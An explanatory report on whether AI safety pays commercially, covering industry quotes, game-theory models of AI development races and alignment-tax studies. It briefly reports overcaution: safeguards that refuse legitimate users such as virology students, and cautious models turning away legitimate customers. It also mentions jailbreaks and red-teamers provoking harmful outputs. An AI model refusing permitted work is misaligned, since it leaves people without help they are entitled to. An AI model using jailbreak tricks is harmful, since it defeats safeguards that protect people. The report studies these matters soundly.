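# Safety as a competitive advantage: the evidence for the claim, and what institutions do when caution is slower

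## The claim that safety helps one win

Safety in artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping AI systems from doing harm. It includes testing a system before release, making it reliable, stopping criminals from using it and making sure that people can switch it off. This work takes time and money, but institutions that invest in it often argue that it also helps them win. They reason that people trust safe systems and adopt the systems they trust, which puts the institution ahead of its rivals.

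Both officials and executives have made this argument. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in November 2024 that "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption," as TIME reported. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, had called responsible AI the foundation of the trust that the armed forces would need, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. In 2022 she signed a strategy whose goal, according to the Pentagon's AI office, was a trusted AI ecosystem (CDAO, *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey*, 2022). Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the commercial case in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, saying, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'"

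Each of them gave an instrumental justification, which defends safety or ethics as useful for another goal, such as winning a war or a market. A non-instrumental justification treats safety or ethics as required whether or not it helps one win. For example, a general might spare civilians for the instrumental reason that atrocities create insurgents or for the non-instrumental reason that killing civilians is wrong, and would usually give the same orders either way.

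They diverge when the safer option is slower, more expensive or less capable than an available riskier one. Bloomberg Businessweek described a situation at Anthropic in February 2025 that could have led to such a divergence. Days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that the model could help people create bioweapons without the right safeguards. Meanwhile, competitors were rushing their own models to market.

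An institution that waits at such a moment incurs a cost of delay, meaning the revenue, capability or position it loses by acting later than it could. Anthropic had already incurred one when it held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots famous. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought this "had real commercial consequences".

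In economics, an externality is harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, so the market does not price it. Factory smoke is the standard example. If somebody uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have been customers of the chatbot company.

### Five ways safety could pay

The claim bundles together at least five causal chains, which differ in whom they benefit and in what sort of safety they reward.

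The best-known argument is that trust leads to adoption. A business that buys an AI model cannot easily check what it will do, so it looks for signs that the seller has taken care. Daniela Amodei compares Anthropic's reports on its models' limits, and on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), with a carmaker's crash tests. Film of a dummy flying through a car window is alarming, but a buyer may well choose that car after learning that the carmaker used the test to improve it. In the military version of the argument, the user is a soldier. Hicks said that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defense, proposed ethics principles for military AI in its 2019 paper *AI Principles*, where it wanted trust inside the department and public confidence outside it.

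Sellers and users both benefit from this chain. Sellers gain from safety that users can perceive, such as fewer invented facts or better protection of private data, but also from merely appearing safe, because buyers act on what they believe. Candour can even count against a seller. Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic's safety-first positioning with reassuring corporate buyers, then suggested that Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the problem. An earlier Fortune feature on the company carried the heading "Safety leads to sales".

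Reliability can be a competitive advantage even if nobody thinks about trust. A model that makes fewer mistakes gets more work done and needs less checking, so the same improvement makes it both safer and more useful. The Defense Innovation Board gave the example of image classifiers that confuse a turtle with a rifle. A soldier whose targeting software makes that error wastes a shot and may kill a bystander, so the interests of user and bystander partly overlap.

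Safety and reliability differ when it comes to misuse, since a model that gives a terrorist accurate help every time is perfectly reliable but unsafe. Safeguards against terrorists can also get in the way of paying customers. Dario Amodei told CFR that a model has to be smart enough not to be fooled by a user who claims to be taking a virology class and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Some of these users really are taking a virology class, and each refusal makes the product worse for them.

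Another argument is that safety work helps a company by preventing accidents. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked with companies on testing their models, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that if something goes wrong, it can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation. An accident can bring investigations, product withdrawals and frightened customers, and a few weeks of testing may prevent many months of such disruption. But if one company's careful testing averts a scandal, its competitors also benefit without paying for the testing, so each company has some motive to leave the testing to others. The argument is also strongest for accidents that are frequent and small enough for a company to survive. Managers are probably much less influenced by a catastrophe they think unlikely this year than by a rival's launch next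 month.

A good reputation attracts staff and allies as well as customers. According to Daniela Amodei, people who join Anthropic mention its mission and its honesty about both the good and the bad in AI, and this has helped the company keep them. The Defense Innovation Board similarly hoped that openness about the Pentagon's values would help rebuild its ties with universities and technology companies. Those ties had weakened over thirty years, while the private sector had come to own the data and employ the talent that AI requires. The board also saw a contest between democratic and authoritarian norms for military AI, and hoped that other nations would make commitments like the American ones.

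This chain can reach further beyond the buyer than the others, because an engineer may refuse to work for a company that endangers strangers even if no customer minds. But the effect depends on the audience, and conduct that pleases recruits can anger a government. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

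Good conduct may also keep regulators away. The Department of Commerce, which housed the AI Safety Institute, argued that safety "avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation" that could stifle the industry. The whole industry gains from this, including careless firms, and the argument applies only to harms that officials and voters are watching. It has no force where nobody expects regulation. It also fits Anthropic badly, because the company campaigns for regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post that WIRED quoted, meaning roughly that the company wants rules that would suit itself.

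### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has built a larger theory on the appeal of a good reputation. In a race to the bottom, each party cuts safety because the others may do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had set out to create a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Anthropic aimed to show that it could build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something AI companies compete on.

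*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a mechanism that depends on recruits. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with other offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He sometimes sees a similar dynamic among customers and the media, and he compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they are decentralised and people underestimate them.

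Amodei had given an example two years earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said Anthropic spent three or four years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, without any commercial application for it. The research attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the places they had turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then started interpretability teams, some because they were inspired and some because they worried about looking less responsible than a competitor. Either way, Anthropic lost its advantage and had to "invent some new thing". The process is a race because an advantage from safety lasts only until rivals copy it, so a company that wants to keep one has to keep raising the standard. Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a similar account of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It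 was an early safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which risks require which safeguards, and other companies followed with their own within a few months.

The theory is attractive because recruits can care about strangers, so competition for recruits can reward protections that no customer would pay for. The evidence is weaker, since it comes from the head of a company that looks good if the theory is true, and he doesn't say how many recruits were persuaded or how many practices were copied. Both of his examples are also fairly easy to imitate, because a company can hire an interpretability team or publish a policy without delaying any model. Neither example shows whether recruits' preferences could make a rival give up six months of sales, which is a much harder question.

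Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the mechanism still works to some extent from behind, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even so, the theory makes commercial success a means of spreading safety, which limits how cautious a company can be. If it waits too long, it loses the position from which it hoped to influence the others. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

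By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that AI was improving too fast for risk prevention to keep up. He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Anthropic has since delayed its next model on its own, but most of the plan requires other companies and governments to act too. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Developers would not need coordination to protect that advantage if customers already paid enough for the slower option.

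### Where the argument stops

Amodei also told an interviewer that Anthropic is under an incredible amount of commercial pressure and makes things even harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". His sister expects the market to reward safety. Both can be right, because a company's safety work may help it commercially overall even if doing more would not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is deciding how many weeks to test a new model, and each week of waiting costs it $10 million in sales. The first week of tests would find faults that would otherwise cost it $40 million in lost customers, the second would find $20 million worth, and the third only $6 million worth. The company tests for two weeks and releases the model. Its safety team can truthfully tell the board that testing produced a net gain of $40 million. But the same reasoning rules out a third week, which would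 cost $4 million more than it saved.

If the third week would also remove a flaw that threatens $100 million of expected harm to people who have never bought anything from the company, its total benefit would be $106 million, at a cost of $10 million. The company's own calculation would not change, because the extra harm is an externality. If a rival then announced a launch and the cost of delay rose to $25 million a week, the company would stop after one week, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

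The same point holds in general. Let B(s) be what an institution gains from a level of safety s, C(s) what it gives up to reach that level, including what it loses through delay, and H(s) the expected harm to outsiders. Assume that each further step of safety brings smaller gains and requires giving up at least as much as the one before. An institution with only instrumental reasons for safety then raises s until B′(s) = C′(s), where the gain from a little more safety equals the loss. If outsiders count too, the right level is where B′(s) − H′(s) = C′(s). More safety means less harm, so −H′(s) is positive and this level is higher. The gains and losses need not be financial. For an army, the loss might be in tempo or firepower, and the outsiders might be the civilians of another country.

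An instrumental argument therefore supports safety only up to the point where more of it stops being an advantage. A board that adopts a safeguard because it expects a net benefit has also accepted, perhaps without noticing, a reason to drop the safeguard when it no longer expects one.

How much this matters depends on the kind of safety. Buyers suffer most of the harm from an unreliable product or a leak of their data, so the two levels are close together. With catastrophes they can be very far apart. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, according to Nolan, that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so its calculation leaves out any harm beyond that sum, even if a court would hold it liable. As a defender of the instrumental case can point out, liability,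 the threat of regulation and the consciences of staff do make the company take some of the outsiders' losses into account. A company that faces these pressures will stop adding safety later than one that does not, but it will still stop.

### Holding both kinds of reason

The commercial case for safety can still persuade people who reject the premises of moral arguments. A finance director or a rival's chief executive may notice lost contracts and lost recruits. According to Amodei, some companies set up interpretability teams because they did not want to look irresponsible. That motive does not make their research less useful or a safeguard less effective.

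An institution may also hold both kinds of reason at once. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that any advantage gained at the expense of American values would be "self-defeating", which can mean two things. Such an advantage may not last, or it may last but defeat its own purpose, if that purpose was to defend those values. The board seems to have meant both, since it spoke of keeping the department's "technological and ethical advantage" in a single phrase.

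Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the difference this can make. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, his 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, a conflict that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid.

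The reply is sound, but as long as safety is an advantage, outsiders cannot tell from an institution's behavior whether it holds both kinds of reason or only the instrumental kind. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made such a test more consequential. Its 5,300 employees now hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. Some employees will presumably have reasons to do the same, although the race to the top relies on people like them choosing an employer for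 its principles. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not give in to business or political pressure.

### Four questions for every case

Promises of this kind are easy to make until safety conflicts with competitive advantage, so the useful evidence is what institutions did when that happened. The same four questions apply to each institution.

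1. What reason did the institution give for safety? The best evidence dates from before the pressure began, because reasons that people offer afterwards may be excuses.
2. When did caution begin to cost time? An institution that stays careful while care is free has passed no test.
3. What did the institution then do? It might have waited or gone ahead, or it might have rewritten the rule that told it to wait.
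4. What, if anything, bound it? If a statute or a contract forces an institution to wait, its waiting is poor evidence about its reasons.

Stated reasons and binding rules are easy to confuse. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic has gone further by giving an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to appoint four of the company's seven directors. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them.

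## What models of competition predict

In the testing example, a rival's launch gave the company more to lose by delaying, and the company responded by testing less. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out where that loss comes from and how rivals react to one another. Building a model requires them to state the assumptions behind the claim that safety is a competitive advantage, and small changes to those assumptions often reverse the result. These models are too simple to measure how safe any real company is.

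### A moving safety level and a fixed floor

If an institution values safety only for the advantage it brings, its choice of safety level can depend strongly on how much it loses through delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety level of s earns it b√s in trust and loses it c·s through delay. By the same rule as in the testing example, it stops adding safety where the marginal gain, b/(2√s), equals the marginal loss, c, which happens at s = (b/2c)². With b = 10 and c = 1, it chooses a safety level of 25. If a rival's progress raises c to 2, it chooses 6.25, a drop of three quarters, even though customers value safety as much as before.

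A second institution has the same customers and costs, but it never lets safety drop below a fixed floor of 16, whatever happens to c.

| Cost of delay, c | Safety level without a floor | Net gain without a floor | Net gain with a floor of 16 | Price of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | −8 | 16.3 |

At c = 1, both institutions choose 25, so nobody could tell them apart, and the floor costs nothing. At c = 2, the institution with the floor still gains from safety, but 4.5 less than the 12.5 it could have gained. Once c passes 2.5, it would earn more with no safety at all, and somebody has to cover the loss.

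In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer explained why competition makes it hard for firms to absorb the losses that ethical conduct can bring. In one of his examples, an employer who hires children pays lower wages and can charge lower prices. Competitors who refuse to hire children must then accept smaller profits, go out of business or start hiring children too. The practice spreads even if no employer has become greedier. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as something that owners buy with their profits, and competition leaves them with less to spend. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies demand better conduct and can enforce it.

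His account assumes that the misconduct saves money and mostly goes unpunished. If customers or courts punish it heavily enough, it no longer saves money, and competitors have no reason to copy it. The account also suggests that a company with high profit margins can keep to a minimum standard for much longer than one struggling to survive.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model of an AI race explains how rivals push one another to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

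A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

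In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the reduction also makes its AI more dangerous by ε if it wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1.

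Teams choose a lower level of safety, s, when there is more enmity between them, because losing is then worse for them. They also choose a lower s when there are more teams, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster. They choose a higher s when μ is larger, because teams then differ so much in ability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

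The results also depend on what the teams know. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes few precautions if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the smaller the leader's lead over the runner-up, the fewer precautions it takes. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. They also found that adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a weak and therefore reckless team becomes less likely to win.

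The finding about information relies on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team with a lower score can still win. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Competitors who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, and this outweighs the extra risks taken by those who learn that they are close. The paper's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States continued partly because it was uncertain about German progress. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

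Competitors who are behind can be more dangerous than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits unless it catches up. But if the two are bitter enemies and the weaker one is not far behind, it deploys immediately, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people playing a simplified AI race. They often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves was highest, and did so more often when they were behind.

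Nobody buys anything in these races. There are no customers to lose, so safety can pay only by preventing the disaster itself.

### Cheaper safety, spent on performance

Better safety techniques make caution easier, but they may not solve the problem, because a company can use them to deploy more powerful systems instead of reducing risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a new technique cuts this to 5 percent. The company can deploy the same system at half the risk, or it can deploy a more powerful system that was previously too dangerous and now has a 9 percent risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt.

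Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, turned this idea into an interactive model of competing developers. Seat belts usually make drivers safer overall, even if they drive faster as a result. But AI companies also take more risk to outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it can, whose risk falls because it can't trade the extra safety for more performance. Safety research may therefore help most at the most careless companies, while a fairly careful company can trade a modest improvement for performance.

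In the model by Stafford and colleagues, risk compensation can even cause a safety improvement to increase the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because, in the web app's version of the model, it requires a technique that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The more robust conclusion is that better safety techniques will probably reduce the danger by less than one might expect.

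The trade-off between safety and performance also differs between products. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) represents it with θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent and spending on safety stays the same. A high θ means a large safety tax, the paper's term for what this report calls the alignment tax. Where only safe products sell, θ can be close to zero or even negative. The paper's example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it kept crashing. The trust argument is therefore that θ is low, but its value for language models has to be measured.

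Jensen and his co-authors also asked what happens when one developer gets subsidized computing power. If the subsidy is big enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the developer can make its system as safe as it likes. With a smaller subsidy, helping a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it. This matters for the idea that a careful company should stay at the frontier to influence the others, because in this model, whether the company's success makes the world safer depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals.

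### When rivals would cooperate

Rivals may fail to achieve a safer race even if they all prefer one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Each of two companies either develops its AI responsibly or cuts corners. Suppose each earns 10 if both act responsibly and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the other earns 0.

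Suppose two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each earns 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the other earns 0. Each company therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both do and earn 4 instead of 10.

Now suppose that customers punish a company that is more careless than its rival, so that it earns 8 instead of 12. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, a careful company earns 10p on average and a careless one earns 8p + 4(1 − p). Being careful is therefore more profitable if p is above two thirds. If the law also makes both companies pay for accidents, so that each earns only 1 when both are careless, the threshold falls to one third. Customers and courts can thus make care the more profitable choice, but only if the rival is sufficiently likely to be careful too.

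Companies generally cooperate more readily when they trust each other, when mutual care is valuable and mutual carelessness harmful, and when neither would lose much if the other were careless or gain much by being careless itself. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues assumed that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledged that latecomers often do better in other markets because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Where that happens, companies have less reason to rush.

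Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily check whether a model is safe, outsiders bear much of the harm, and companies can escape strict rules by moving abroad.

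Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's. Askell and her co-authors suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose serious penalties. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long term.

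*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) contains a formal version of the trust argument. Two teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but outsiders may expose a team that ignores safety, and then nobody adopts its product. If ignoring safety makes a team three times as fast, a careless team that isn't exposed wins three quarters of the market against a careful rival, whereas a careful team would win half. Leaving aside accidents and the cost of precautions, caution is therefore the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above one third. Customers may well notice a chatbot's invented facts that often, but they are much less likely to notice that its maker skipped a test for bioweapons.

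### Races under a shared danger

Some economic models from 2026 leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is lower than a firm's top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

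In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A single number, the effective hazard, represents the danger of racing. The model has three possible outcomes.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms starting level with safety research cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
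- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of circumstances is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing together. But a firm with a small lead that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small difference is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. The outcome depends on the firms' expectations, because both can pace purely out of self-interest if each believes the other will pace as long as it does and race otherwise.

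Such a pacing arrangement requires each firm to know what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms can hide new models until release, a longer delay before release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information increased the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate.

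The firms in this model hold back only because of the danger to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also took some account of the losses to society. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new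 study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In the same model, a firm can lead by example. If it credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A policy that the firm can rewrite under pressure is a weak commitment, because rivals have less reason to believe it.

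Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, was less optimistic about a single company's restraint. Gan models three labs that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent. If one lab adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partially, and the industry gets only some of the benefit.

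Gan also tested what happens if every lab spends more on safety without agreeing to slow down. Raising the safety share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent reduces the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, a substantial reduction but far smaller than the one from a common limit on research.

Gan stresses that these figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the simulated labs raced at that speed. The model can show how much difference a common rule would make if real labs raced that fast, but it provides no evidence that they do.

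Competition can also make companies wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between launching a product now and testing it privately before a later launch. When the first to launch gains a large share of the market, both may launch too early, especially if their technologies are so similar that both products are likely to be safe or unsafe together. But similarity also lets each firm learn from the other's launch whether its own product is safe. If private tests are not very informative, each may then prefer to let its rival go first and take the risk. A company that delays a model may therefore be waiting for a competitor to test the technology on the public, rather than acting out of concern for others.

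### Rewarding what managers can measure

An institution that wants both speed and safety may still get too little safety because of how it rewards its staff. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides limited effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying for the measured one draws effort away from the other.

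In a standard example, a school that pays teachers according to test results gives them reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. If the neglected task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.

Speed is much easier to measure than safety in AI development. Everyone can see when a model comes out, but a team that prevents a disaster has the same record as a careless team that has been lucky. A bonus for early launches will therefore tend to draw engineers away from safety work, even if the chief executive cares about both. The Pentagon's deployment-speed metrics create the same kind of incentive.

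The result holds only if the two tasks compete for effort. If careful testing also prevents later delays, rewarding speed will encourage some testing too. The result also assumes that workers will do some unrewarded work because they find it worthwhile, which is why they do not stop working altogether on a flat salary. Besides paying less for speed, an employer can look for better measures of safety, or give safety work to separate people whose pay does not depend on the launch date, though they will need the power to delay a launch if their findings are to matter.

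### What the equations cannot settle

In the example at the start, the chosen level of safety, (b/2c)², depends only on the ratio of b, which sets the reward for safety, to c, the cost of delay. A competitor's launch raises c, but its published safety tests may raise b by leading customers and recruits to expect more from every company. If b doubles from 10 to 20 while c is 2, safety rises from 6.25 back to 25. With his "race to the top", Amodei is in effect claiming that companies raise b for one another by more than they raise c. The formula is equally compatible with the opposite, so testing the claim requires evidence about customers, recruits and rivals.

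Real competitors also differ in ways that many models leave out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists both assumptions among its limitations. A government with a larger army, or a company with richer investors, might be able to keep a safety floor that would ruin its rival if the rival kept it too.

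A model of competition cannot show what a real institution wants, because whoever builds it has to decide in advance what the players want. If a company waits when rushing is the best strategy in the model, it may be acting on principle, or its managers may expect a scandal to do more damage than the economist assumed.

Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit to study a kind of worst case, but they did not think this was a plausible description of companies. They warned that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". Their payoff table suggests that this could happen through managers' expectations. A manager who has learned to expect every competitor to cut corners assigns a low value to p, and when p is low, being careful has the lower expected payoff.

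## Whether making a model safer makes it better or worse

How much a careful company gives up to its rivals depends partly on how safety training affects a model's usefulness. The company gives up little or nothing if the training also makes the model more useful, but if it makes the model worse at its job, every cautious choice helps a less careful competitor. Researchers can test this by making a model safer and comparing it with the original. They call a loss of ability, speed or money an alignment tax and a gain an alignment bonus.

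### When safety looked free

The first results were encouraging. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it listed other story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

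The contractors then compared the two models' answers to requests like those OpenAI's customers sent. When both models had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

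The training also initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in removed much of the loss, but not all. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such losses because a drop in performance gives people a reason to use a more capable but less aligned model.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Some crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that the model could learn to avoid it.

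Small models did worse on many kinds of tests after this training. But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions without worked examples, and as well as before on questions with them. The training also improved the programming of models already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment compromises the abilities of large models. Four months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that milder interventions did not harm large models either. Since models were getting larger, it seemed that the loss of ability would disappear by itself.

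These results made it look as if safety training didn't make models less useful, partly because the researchers compared the trained models with raw ones, which are difficult to use. The same training taught a model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, so a large gain from following instructions could hide a smaller loss from refusals. Bai and colleagues pointed out that InstructGPT had no specific training in harmlessness. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. The standard tests also gave a cautious model few reasons to refuse, so they could not show how often it would turn away a legitimate customer.

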